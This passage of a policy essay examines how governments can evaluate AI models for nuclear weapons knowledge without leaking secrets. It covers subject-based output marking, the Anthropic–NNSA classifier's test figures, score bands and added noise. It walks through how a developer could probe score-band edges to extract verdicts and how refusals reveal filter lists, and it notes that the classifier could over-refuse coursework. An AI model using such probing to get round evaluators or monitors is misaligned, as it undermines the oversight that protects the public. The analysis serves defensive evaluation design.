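Mixing takes a lot of expert time, since nine planted designs for every output would make the reading ten times as long. Reviewing outputs in batches takes less time because the outputs also help conceal one another, but if the model is nearly always wrong, each batch still needs some planted correct designs. The group can remove the designs it planted before anyone reports totals.

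#### Times, scripts and logs

The standing reply goes out on receipt, but any message sent after the review should go out on a date set beforehand, even if the reviewers finish early. A developer that hears back about nonsense in two days and about a plausible design in three weeks will soon learn to tell from the delay which designs are plausible. Invoices can reveal the same thing if they list hours for each item, so the evaluator should charge a flat fee.

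If the review runs late, the contact should still send a prepared message on the fixed date, rather than ask for more time on a particular output. The evaluator can make delays rare by allowing more time than the slowest planted item has ever taken. Urgent dangers need a separate reporting route inside the government that the developer can't see.

Scripts are easy to write for practical problems, such as a file that won't open, but harder to write for requests for clarification, which can reveal what a reviewer noticed. If she asks the developer to explain the seventh choice in a design, the developer learns that this choice interested her. She could instead ask for an explanation of every choice in every item, or question a copy of the model that runs where the developer can't read her prompts. If she has to use the developer's servers, she should write all her prompts in advance, because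 a follow-up written after reading an answer shows what caught her attention.

Scripts will also frustrate reviewers, just as Livermore's rules frustrated its designers. A developer may submit something based on a misunderstanding that an expert could clear up in one sentence. The evaluator can reduce such misunderstandings by first testing the instructions on harmless material, when people can talk freely about what went wrong.

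The log should record every session and message, including those in which nothing unusual happened. If reviewers make entries only after an alarming output, anyone who sees an entry can tell that they were alarmed. Dobson and colleagues' report went to a congressional committee with a sheet for each reader to initial and date, and an evaluator could use a similar sheet to track who has opened each output.

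People who see the experts' reactions should keep records too. The secretary who collected the seminar notices may never have realised what she had revealed, and we know about it only because the designers wrote it down. A developer's staff could note any remark, delay or change of mood that they took as a hint. These notes would be sensitive because they might contain a correct guess, so the staff should send them straight to a cleared inspector, who should acknowledge every note in the same words.

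## Labelling output by subject rather than by correctness

Even reviewers who never show a reaction reveal something about which outputs are correct if they choose which ones to restrict. Marking outputs by subject removes that choice. Right and wrong designs on the same subject get the same mark, so people can't use it to tell them apart. The provisional marks in US law work this way while they last. A developer can write a lasting rule on the same principle for staff without clearances to apply.

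### Writing the rule

A marking rule should name questions without giving their answers. The invented design has ten choices between option A and option B, and B is the right option for the fourth choice. Each rule in the table would mark the working design.

| Mark an output if it... | Same design with A as the fourth choice | What readers of the rule learn |
|---|---|---|
| gives B for the fourth choice | Not marked | The right option for the fourth choice |
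| discusses the fourth choice | Marked | That the fourth choice matters |
| proposes or compares options for any choice | Marked | Nothing beyond the subject |
| mentions the field at all | Marked, as are history essays | Nothing beyond the subject |

Naming particular choices in a rule can reveal a lot, even if the rule doesn't include the correct option for any of them. There are 120 ways to pick three choices out of ten, so a reader who had no idea which three mattered would learn log₂(120), or nearly seven, bits of information from a list that named them.

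Very broad rules avoid this problem but mark a great deal that nobody needs to protect. A good compromise is the narrowest heading that an official public document already uses, because repeating it tells nobody anything new. The Code of Federal Regulations' list of areas that officials presume to be Restricted Data is a natural source. A rule based on it might read:

> Mark every output that proposes, compares, corrects or evaluates any part of a nuclear weapon design, even if it is sketchy or seems wrong. Do not mark accounts of history, policy, medicine or power generation that contain no such passage. When in doubt, mark the output. Do not ask anyone with access to classified information about a particular output.

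The words "whether or not it seems right" are there to stop a confident engineer from throwing out output she thinks is nonsense. The last sentence matters most at a company that employs former weapons scientists, because their advice on a borderline case would depend on what they know.

### Testing the rule on matched designs

Staff without clearances should draft the subject list from public sources, since they can't write in a secret they don't know. Cleared experts can then check the list for gaps. When they find one, they should ask for a broader heading without naming the missing item. For example, an expert who wants the list to cover a fourth design choice would ask for "all design choices", and the developer would learn only that its draft was too narrow.

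The developer also has to decide how detailed an output must be before it gets a mark. A high threshold excludes vague designs, which help nobody, but it can also make correct designs more likely to be marked, because a model that understands a subject may write about it in more detail than one that is guessing. Requiring fluency or consistent use of technical terms could have the same effect. A low threshold, such as marking any output that settles at least one design choice, reduces this effect.

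If a classifier does the marking, it can learn such patterns from its training examples. For example, if most of the designs labelled sensitive happen to have option B in fourth place, the classifier may associate B itself with sensitivity. The developer can prevent this without knowing which option is right by writing further versions of each synthetic design with the choices switched at random, and giving them all the same label. Each option then appears about equally often under that label.

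Only cleared staff can check whether this has worked, because the check requires knowing which designs are right. They write pairs of outputs that match in subject, length and style, one right and one wrong, and apply the rule to both. This work must be done on a classified system. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA recently authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, and the check could be done there. The environment's stated purpose is to support a government programme that applies AI to science, so an evaluator would need NNSA's agreement to use it for this check.

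The team then compares the marking rates. Say it writes 500 pairs, and the classifier marks 490 of the right designs (98%) and 480 of the wrong ones (96%). The rates are close, so a mark would raise a developer's confidence that a design is right only from 60% to 60.5%. A missing mark would lower it from 60% to 43%, because the classifier leaves 2% of the right designs and 4% of the wrong ones unmarked, a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

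In this example, the classifier missed both designs in 8 pairs, which suggests a gap in the subject list. It marked only the right design in 12 pairs and only the wrong one in 2. A classifier whose marks didn't depend on correctness would be equally likely to make either kind of split, and would produce a result at least as uneven as 12 to 2 only about 1.3% of the time. The team should conclude that the marks depend on correctness somehow.

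One remedy is to lower the score at which the classifier marks an output. This brings both rates closer to 100%, but the classifier will also mark more history essays. If it marked all 1,000 designs in a fresh test, the team could be fairly confident that it misses no more than about 0.6% of either kind. A missing mark would be rare, though it might still be informative.

The team should not show or describe the 12 pairs to the developer. A safer message is "Not yet equal, lower the threshold." The team should also limit the number of rounds, because a long series of test results can reveal the test items, and keep the pairs out of the classifier's training data. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critique of the AI industry's involvement in nuclear power, warns that models trained on sensitive nuclear data will embed some of it, and that outsiders can extract training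 data by observing a model's predictions. A classifier trained on real designs could therefore expose parts of them outside the building.

### The classifier built by Anthropic and NNSA

Anthropic and NNSA announced their classifier in August 2025. It can flag concerning queries as they arrive, and NNSA's risk indicators help it separate conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

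Neither side could show the other its most realistic test material, because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used synthetic prompts instead, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, harmful or benign. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

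This procedure let NNSA help without saying whether any technical claim was true. It was also easier than labelling designs, because most questions contain no claim that a label could confirm.

Labels can still reveal information. If NNSA changes a label from benign to harmful, the company learns that an innocent-looking subject is important, and the more surprising the change, the more it learns. How much the rounds of feedback revealed depends on how specific NNSA was, because corrections to whole headings would have revealed less than corrections to individual prompts.

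### What the test figures imply

The classifier labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. The other 5.2% of harmful prompts were labelled benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported these as benign conversations labelled harmful, but later corrected the error.

Together, the figures show how many of the test prompts were harmful. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the share of harmful prompts, h, must satisfy

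0.052 × h = 0.038

so h is about 0.73. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, between 71% and 75% of the prompts were harmful.

The overall accuracy is less impressive given that a program that labelled everything harmful would have scored 73%. In live traffic, where very few conversations are concerning, a program that flagged nothing would be almost perfectly accurate. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are better measures because neither depends on the mix of prompts.

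Both rates come from a small test of 300 prompts. About 219 would have been harmful and about 81 benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. On a sample of that size, a measured detection rate of 94.8% is compatible with a true rate from about 91% to 97%.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the classifier wrongly flagged a share r of benign prompts, the chance of its flagging none of 81 would be

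(1 − r)⁸¹

This chance falls below 5% only when r is above about 3.6%, so the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

The difference between zero and 4% would be large in practice. If ten of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would mean the classifier flagged about 3,600 harmless conversations along with nine or ten harmful ones. At 0.1%, it would flag about 100 harmless ones. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

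The figures may also be somewhat flattering if Anthropic measured the refined classifier on prompts that it had already used to refine it.

The main limitation for secrecy is that the three published figures compare harmful prompts with benign ones and don't measure whether the classifier treats correct and incorrect content alike. Suppose half of the harmful prompts had contained correct technical material and half incorrect, and the classifier had missed only prompts in the incorrect half. The figures would be the same, but the absence of a flag would strongly suggest that the material was wrong. An evaluator who wants to use this classifier for marking would still have to run the test on matched pairs.

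### Live traffic and other developers

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of its live traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about the Middle East. These errors exposed a weakness of the synthetic prompts, which were clearly harmful or clearly benign, while real conversations often fall between the two.

The classifier also caught queries from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who test systems by trying to misuse them and didn't know the classifier was running. This is mildly encouraging, but the red-teamers were using deliberately concerning prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say how many they sent. Live traffic also has no correct labels to check against, so nobody can calculate how many concerning conversations the classifier missed.

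Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The programming may well be easy, but the indicators and the checks on the labels came from NNSA, so another developer would need the agency's cooperation to do the same. A shared list of indicators would help protect secrets, because if each company drew its own line between permitted and forbidden questions, outsiders could learn something by comparing where the lines fell.

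By March 2026 NNSA's cooperation was uncertain even for Anthropic. President Trump's order gave agencies six months to phase out the company's technology, and Salem quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of that technology. Anthropic can run the classifier on its own traffic without having the government as a customer. But a list of indicators can go out of date as models improve, and the company can't check a revised list against secrets it doesn't know.

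### What users can learn from refusals

If a model's refusals follow a detailed subject list instead of a broad public heading, they will gradually reveal the list to users, even if the developer never publishes it. NNSA wrote its indicators at a level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read them, but that doesn't mean the public should be able to work them out.

A filter that checks only the question can't reveal anything about the model's answer, because it runs before there is one. But if a filter blocks one drafted answer and passes another to the same question, the difference must come from the drafts. A developer will probably want both filters, since a harmless question sometimes leads to a sensitive answer. It should then use the same headings, refusal message and delay for both, so that users can't tell which one was triggered.

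It is safer for the model to decline the whole subject at the start, because refusing partway through an answer reveals more, just as a cleared expert does by falling silent.

A developer can avoid sending users any signal by having the classifier alert only the developer's own reviewers. Anthropic describes its classifier mainly as a tool for monitoring misuse, and monitoring doesn't have to change what the user sees. But the user still gets the answer, so silent flags suit questions that are worrying only as part of a pattern. Closing an account straight after a particular conversation would also reveal the flag.

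As with a no-comment rule, tightening a filter soon after a cleared expert's visit suggests that she found something. Updates on a fixed schedule that cover whole subject headings reveal less. In an emergency, the developer may have to act at once and accept the leak.

### Criticisms of subject-based marks

Khlaaf argues that a filter is pointless if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. This argument is weaker against marking outputs than against refusing to answer. A developer that marks outputs has wasted some secure storage on worthless material if she is right, but has protected the outputs from the start if she is wrong. It can mark them without knowing whether she is right, whereas a refusal denies users an answer either way.

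The AI Now Institute also argues that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse, and that attackers can bypass any guardrail. It is discussing the use of AI in reactor licensing and weapons work, which would give companies access to sensitive data. Their lack of expertise is a good reason to label output by subject, because staff can apply a broad heading without recognising a secret. They do need help checking the list of headings for gaps, which NNSA gave Anthropic.

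The point about guardrails is harder to answer. A simple rule can work well during an assessment because the developer has little reason to disguise its model's outputs. But some members of the public will disguise their questions, and a detection rate from synthetic prompts is poor evidence of how well a classifier would detect them. A developer shouldn't rely on the classifier as the only barrier.

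Broader headings reveal less, but they also block more legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that an overcautious system might refuse nuclear engineering coursework. No choice of wording fully removes this tradeoff.

Labelling by subject is more manageable if a mark doesn't always lead to a refusal. In an assessment, a mark only determines where staff store a file, so marking too much does little harm. For public use, the developer can refuse a narrower set of subjects and give verified students and reactor engineers wider access. These exceptions reveal nothing about correctness as long as the developer bases them on who is asking and not on what the model would answer.

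Staff who see the same mark on nonsense every day may stop taking it seriously. If software automatically moved every marked file into protected storage, security would depend less on their attention.

A subject-based mark doesn't show whether a model is capable. A model that writes 400 absurd designs and one that writes 400 working designs will both get 400 marks. If the totals differed because of the designs' quality, the marks would leak information about which designs work. A developer therefore can't cite a small number of marks as evidence that its model is safe, and more marks after a release may mean only that the news has made people curious about nuclear weapons. The 94.8% detection rate measures the classifier, and would be the same whether the model could design a working weapon or only a convincing fake.

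## Reporting results to the developer

A subject-based mark protects an output but doesn't show whether the model that wrote it is dangerous. The developer needs to know this to decide whether to release the model, which safeguards to add, and how tightly to guard the model's files against theft. None of these decisions requires knowing which design is right. An evaluator can therefore report on the model without commenting on individual designs, though even that report can reveal which ones are right.

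| Form of report | What the developer can do with it | What it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Classified addendum for cleared staff | Fix particular weaknesses and dispute the finding | Everything to a few people, and hints to their colleagues |
| Total or grade for a test set | Compare models and apply a release rule | A little about each output, and more with every repeat |
| Instruction to add safeguards | Comply | That the model did well, unless every developer gets the same instruction |
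| Test built from unclassified material | Publish, repeat and improve on the results | Nothing, if nobody who knows the secrets chose or graded the questions |

### Classified addenda for cleared staff

An evaluator can put everything secret in an addendum that only the developer's cleared employees may read. A safety lead with a clearance and a need to know could learn from it that the model gets all but the fourth of a design's ten choices right. She could then dispute the grading with the experts, or check whether a planned safeguard covers the weakness.

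The engineers who write the filters don't have clearances, and the executive who decides on the release probably doesn't either. If the assessor asks the engineers for extra training examples on the fourth design choice, they learn what the addendum said. She can avoid this by choosing from a short menu that the company wrote before the assessment, such as "release as planned", "release with the strict nuclear filter" and "delay". They then learn the overall result, but not which part of a design led to it.

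The mere existence of an addendum can also reveal the result. If the evaluator writes one only after finding a correct design, a colleague who sees the safety lead leave for the secure room can guess why. Every assessment should therefore have an addendum, even if it says only that the experts found nothing, and the same people should read it each time.

Cleared employees also have a conflict of interest. Their employer wants to release the model, and no colleague can check whether they have played down a warning. The company can reduce this risk by sending two readers from different departments and recording each one's pick separately.

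### Instructions without reasons

The evaluator can withhold the finding and tell the developer only what to do, such as adding a strict nuclear filter before release. The developer can comply, but it can't judge whether a less burdensome measure would work or notice if the evaluator has made a mistake.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can produce a working design. The government sends the instruction for 90% of the models that can and 10% of those that can't, so receiving it has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the developer's estimate to 79%. Hearing nothing lowers it to about 5%. If the government sent the same instruction to every developer whose models exceeded some published size, the instruction would reveal nothing about what any of those models can produce.

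The risk indicators that NNSA gave Anthropic are close to this kind of report. They described which conversations the company should watch for, and NNSA didn't need to include a finding about what the company's model could do.

A developer can make the instruction unnecessary by adopting the safeguards first. Anthropic describes taking this approach to chemical and biological weapons in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but it treats the model as if it could and applies the matching protections. It also notes that knowing exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the necessary protections are in place.

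If a developer did the same for nuclear weapons, the government would not have to give a verdict. But if the model were harmless, its users would face restrictions meant for a dangerous one. The approach also doesn't help once the developer has applied its strongest safeguards and has to decide whether to release the model at all.

### Tests built from unclassified material

A developer can avoid leaks by testing its model only on public knowledge. OpenAI did this for o1, an early reasoning model, in December 2024. The o1 system card states that OpenAI could not fully assess certain steps in weapons development without secret material, and OpenAI's later document on Deep research states the same limit.

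A low score on a test of textbook questions is reassuring, because a model that fails them is unlikely to complete a secret design. A high score is less informative, because it shows only that the model knows what is in the textbooks, and more models will score high as they improve. The developer can at least publish its questions and scores so that outsiders can repeat the test.

A test that contains no secrets can still reveal them if someone who knows them chooses the questions. If a former weapons designer picks 200 topics from a textbook that covers a thousand, the selection may show which chapters matter to weapons design. Staff without clearances should therefore choose the questions and also draft the subject list for marking.

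### What governments have told developers

NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-known case of classified testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, published during the pilot, reports that testing began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025, by which time it would also cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment before. It did not disclose the findings because the testing was sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that wanted to run their own tests.

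Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a digest of a WIRED article, quotes Marina Favaro, who oversees Anthropic's national security partnerships, as saying that NNSA has tested successive Claude models in its secure cloud and given the company feedback. Neither account describes the form of that feedback. The public has seen a classifier and its test scores, but no grade for any model.

Anthropic was sensible to withhold the findings from the start. If it had published a reassuring result for its first model and nothing for the second, readers would have had reason to worry about the second.

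System cards can create this kind of contrast by accident. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 both have a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The May 2026 summary for Claude Opus 4.8 names chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, and the July card for Opus 5 has no nuclear heading in its table of contents. The simplest explanation is probably that Anthropic changed how it organises its cards, since the weapons thresholds in the Opus 5 card are all chemical or biological. But a suspicious reader could connect the change with the Trump administration's February order to stop using the company's technology, or with a finding that Anthropic is not allowed to publish. A developer could avoid such speculation by keeping a nuclear heading in every card, with the same sentence under it each time.

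The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models from several companies. When the administration renamed and reorganised it in June 2025, its tasks included leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By May 2026 it also had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Experts from across government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

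Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Tests of such a version show what the model can do, while tests of the public version, which has safeguards, show whether the filters work. A developer needs the first result to decide how carefully to guard the model's files against theft, and the second to decide whether to fix its filters. The evaluator should label the two results clearly, or the developer may mistake a warning about theft for a warning about its filters.

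The UK AI Security Institute covered nuclear risk in its assessment of Opus 4.6, but the sections credited to it in the Opus 5 card concern cyberattacks and the model's own behaviour.

A recent US order on cyber capabilities shows how a government might report a classified grade. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Companies that join the voluntary scheme can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

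A nuclear version of this scheme would give the developer a single yes or no about the whole model, which reveals far less than a verdict on a design. But the order lets companies ask about models still under development and sets no limit on how often they ask. A developer could submit versions saved at successive stages of training and see when the answer changed. Outsiders could also infer the answer from the 30-day period if they noticed that only some models reached trusted partners late.

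### Adding noise to single answers

An evaluator who has to answer questions about single outputs can make each answer less certain by randomising some of them. Suppose the expert's verdicts are always true, and a computer tosses a coin for each output. On heads, it reports the expert's verdict. On tails, it tosses again to choose between reporting "correct" and "wrong". Survey researchers use a similar method, called randomised response, to ask people about embarrassing behaviour.

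Under this scheme, a right design gets "correct" 75% of the time, because half its answers are true and half of the rest are "correct" by chance. A wrong design gets "correct" 25% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3, so one "correct" raises the developer's confidence that a design is right from 60% to about 82%. The expert's plain verdict, with a likelihood ratio of 19, would have raised it to 97%.

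Repeated questions undo this protection. If the developer submits the same design five times, the computer tosses new coins each time, and all five answers are "correct", the ratio is

3⁵ = 243

and the developer's confidence reaches 99.7%. A right design gets five in a row only about 24% of the time. But even four "correct" answers and one "wrong" give a ratio of 27, which is enough for 98%.

The computer therefore has to fix its answer to a design once and return that answer whenever anyone asks about the design again. It must also give near copies the same answer, or the developer could change a trivial detail and get a fresh coin toss. Reusing the toss but not the answer is worse than reusing neither. Suppose a design and its near copy share a toss. On heads, each gets its own true verdict, and on tails, both get the same random answer. If the two answers differ, the developer knows that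 the coin came up heads and that both answers are true.

Deciding what counts as a near copy is hard. The evaluator needs a rule that a clerk can apply, such as treating designs that differ in only one choice as copies of each other. But in the invented design with ten two-way choices, a chain of single changes links every candidate to every other. If the evaluator applied the rule strictly, all 1,024 candidates would share one answer. If she broke the chain somewhere, two designs on either side of the break would get separate answers, and the developer could compare them.

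Noise also makes a quarter of the answers false. A developer that trusted them would throw away its notes on some correct designs and secure its notes on some incorrect ones, so it still has to protect all its notes based on their subject. Noise doesn't make an answer lawful under the no-comment rule either, because an expert who passes on true verdicts half the time is still commenting on accuracy.

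Over many different designs, the developer can largely correct for the false answers. If 200 of 2,000 designs are right, the computer will report "correct" for about 600 of them, or 30%. The developer can subtract the 25% it would expect if every design were wrong and double the remaining 5% to get the true share of 10%. Its estimate will usually be within about four percentage points. With only 200 designs, the estimate could easily be off by 12 points, which would make an estimate of 10% almost useless. If the developer wants only the share of correct designs, the evaluator has no reason to release the individual answers.

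### One band for 200 outputs

Suppose the evaluator grades 200 outputs and reports only whether the number of correct designs falls in the low band (0 to 19), the medium band (20 to 59), or the high band (60 or more). Before the test, the developer can adopt a rule such as releasing a model without extra nuclear safeguards only if it falls in the low band. A single report carries at most log₂(3), or about 1.6, bits of information. The evaluator should not create a separate band for zero, because reporting it would reveal that all 200 outputs were wrong.

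Even if the developer sees only a score band, it can learn whether a particular design is correct by changing one output. Suppose 19 of the 200 designs are correct, which puts the set in the low band, and the medium band starts at 20. The developer replaces an output it knows to be nonsense with a design it is curious about, and submits the set again. If the band rises to medium, the new design must be correct, because nothing else has changed.

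One more correct design moves the total into the next band only if the total is already at the top of its band. If the total were equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 59, the chance of that would be one in 40. With bands only five wide, it would be one in five. Wide bands therefore protect well against accidents.

Reporting results in bands doesn't protect against a developer that looks for the edge of a band. Suppose 35 of the original outputs are correct, which only the evaluator knows. The developer replaces different numbers of outputs with nonsense, always starting from the first, and checks whether the reported band changes.

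| Outputs replaced with nonsense | Correct designs left (hidden from the developer) | Band reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | Medium |
| 1 to 100 | 18 | Low |
| 1 to 50 | 27 | Medium |
| 1 to 75 | 22 | Medium |
| 1 to 88 | 20 | Medium |
| 1 to 94 | 19 | Low |
| 1 to 91 | 20 | Medium |
| 1 to 92 | 20 | Medium |
| 1 to 93 | 19 | Low |

After nine reports, the developer knows that output 93 is correct, because replacing it lowered the band. It also has a set with exactly 19 correct designs. It can now replace one of the nonsense items with any design, and the band will rise only if that design is correct. The developer can therefore learn from each further report whether a design of its choice is correct. Wider bands would not have slowed the search, because each report roughly halves the number of places where the edge could be, so 200 places take eight steps however wide the bands are.

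The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the questions herself, running the model on a system the developer can't see, and using fresh questions for every report. Then no two sets differ by a single output, and the developer doesn't have the outputs that the total describes. NNSA's testing inside its own secure environment would allow this. If the developer has to supply the outputs, the evaluator should at least refuse sets that overlap with earlier ones or contain near copies. If a set contained 200 versions of one design, the band would reveal how the evaluator judged that design.

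Hiding the outputs doesn't stop the developer from learning which design is correct if they all answer the same question. Suppose the evaluator asks the model for the same design 200 times, 80 of the answers are correct, and the wrong ones are all different. If she reports a total of 80, the developer can ask its own copy of the model 200 times and look for the design that recurs. Reporting only that the score was in the high band would help the developer nearly as much. If she spreads the test over 200 different questions, the total doesn't point to any particular answer.

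None of these precautions work if the model is nearly always right. Telling its developer that 90% of the designs were correct also reveals that almost any design the model writes next is probably correct. This is a reason to start the top band as low as 60 correct designs out of 200. A developer whose model falls in that band knows that it has a serious problem, but not whether the model is right 30% of the time or always.

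### Limits on the number of reports

An evaluator can also add noise to the total before she works out the band. Suppose a computer adds or subtracts a random whole number, with each step further from zero 10% less likely than the one before. Replacing one wrong design with a right one changes the true total by one. Any given noisy total, or band worked out from it, is then at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as probable with the right design as with the wrong one.

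The noise shifts the total by nine or ten on average. That could easily put a set of 200 in the wrong band, but it would hardly matter in a set of 2,000 with bands ten times as wide. With a large test set, the evaluator can therefore protect each design and still report a useful result.

Each report gets new noise, so the ratios multiply from one report to the next. After eight reports on sets that differ only in one design, the ratio could reach 2.3, enough to raise the developer's confidence in that design from 60% to 78%. After 28 reports it could reach 19, the same as for the expert's plain verdict. To keep it below 2, an evaluator would have to stop after six reports. Swapping ten copies at once could exceed that limit in a single report, with a ratio of 2.9.

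The limit has to cover models as well as designs. A company could train two otherwise identical versions of a model, one with a particular public paper in its training data and one without, and have both graded. If only the version trained on the paper reached the high band, the company would learn that the paper mattered without submitting a design. The evaluator can reduce this risk by reporting only on models the company has committed to releasing, and by issuing one report per model on a date fixed in advance.

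These limits make the report less useful to an honest developer. A company that adds a safeguard after a "high" result will want to know whether it worked, but a rule of one report per model forbids a second test. The evaluator could save part of the allowance for one retest with fresh questions. For day-to-day work, the company can run its unclassified tests as often as it likes.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

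A developer that announces "the government tested our model and we are releasing it" is asking the public to trust a test that no outsider can repeat. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has called Anthropic's nuclear safeguard "security theater". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects that, under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes.

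This objection is strong because both sides of a secret assessment may prefer good news. The developer wants to release its product, and an agency may not want to obstruct a company that its political superiors favour. If the assessment is wrong, the public may not find out for years.

Events in 2026 give people more reason for distrust. In June, officials including the national cyber director told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing internally. A month earlier, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement of CAISI's new agreements was no longer on the Commerce Department's site.

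By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians could soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

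Stopping all public reports protects secrets better than dropping one awkward report, because it reveals nothing about any particular model. But the government has also kept the testing procedure secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the voluntary framework in August without releasing it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for information and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

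Hiding a procedure is harder to justify than hiding a result. Officials can reasonably withhold test questions, because developers might train their models on them. But the number of reports a company may receive, the width of the bands and the rules for choosing experts reveal nothing about a weapon, and outsiders need them to judge whether the assessment was serious. The defences described here don't depend on keeping these rules secret. In the search for the edge of a band, for example, the developer already knew where the bands began.

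If the procedure is public, a developer can say something useful in its system card without revealing the result:

> A government agency assessed this model for nuclear weapons risk, using a procedure it published before the test. We do not publish or describe the result for any model. We apply the nuclear safeguards described in this card to all our models, whatever the result.

A reader can check the procedure and test the safeguards, but still has to take the first sentence on trust, because an agency could publish good rules and ignore them.

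Cleared auditors could check that the results reported to the developer don't confirm a secret design. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation acknowledges that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

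The proposal concerns cyber capabilities and would need some changes for weapon design. The best-qualified auditors would come from the national weapons laboratories, but Anthropic names the Department of Energy's laboratories as partners in building its classifier, so some laboratories could end up auditing their own work. They also depend on the department for money. Auditors from a centre with a different sponsor would be more independent, though fewer would understand the physics. In a mixed team, weapons specialists could regrade a random sample of outputs while outsiders check that nobody changed a grade under pressure.

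The auditors also need a safe way to report publicly. They can state whether the agency followed its procedure and how often its reviewers misjudged planted items, since neither statement depends on how well the model did. If they find a serious breach, they can say so without describing the output involved. They should publish on the same date every year.

Legislators can go further than auditors because they can demand explanations from the people in charge and cut their budget. One of Livermore's reports on the Nth Country Experiment went to a congressional committee, so there is a precedent for showing legislators the results of this kind of work. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing, according to the Associated Press. But few legislators can judge a weapon design, and members of the president's party may not want to embarrass him. GAO, Congress's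 watchdog, could help with the lack of expertise, since it has already had experts judge attack plans written by commercial models.

Committee members have to follow the same rules as everyone else who knows the answer. If a chair tells reporters that she "slept well" after one classified briefing but says nothing after the next, they can infer that the first result was reassuring and the second was not.

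## Comparing an output with a secret reference by cryptography

Researchers have developed cryptographic methods for inspecting nuclear warheads and screening orders of synthetic DNA that can hide both things being compared. Similar methods could let a machine compare a model's output with the government's secret design (the reference) while showing people as little as possible. They would still reveal whether the two match, which is itself secret when someone judges a rederived design. Everyone who learns the result, from the reviewer to the committee chair, can give it away.

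### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Future arms control treaties may limit individual warheads, including those in storage. An inspector would then have to confirm that an object in a closed container is a warhead of the declared type. The host country, which owns the warhead, can't let her learn how it is built.

One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object, analyses the secret data internally and shows only a green or red light. The device can check attributes, which are agreed, unclassified properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium. It can also compare the object's radiation signature with that of a template, a warhead the inspector already accepts as genuine. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the attribute method from 1996 to 2002. The weakness of the attribute method is that a host who knows the thresholds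 also knows exactly which kinds of cheating the device will miss.

The Los Alamos paper *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* explains that the measurements are classified but the result of comparing them with unclassified thresholds is not. The host has already declared that the object is a warhead, so a green light reveals nothing the host wanted to hide. But a green light for a developer's design would be a comment on its technical accuracy, which the no-comment rule forbids.

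Both sides also have to trust the device. The host worries that it will leak measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes a reprogrammable device with a separate section for sensitive data, based on a design more than 20 years old.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

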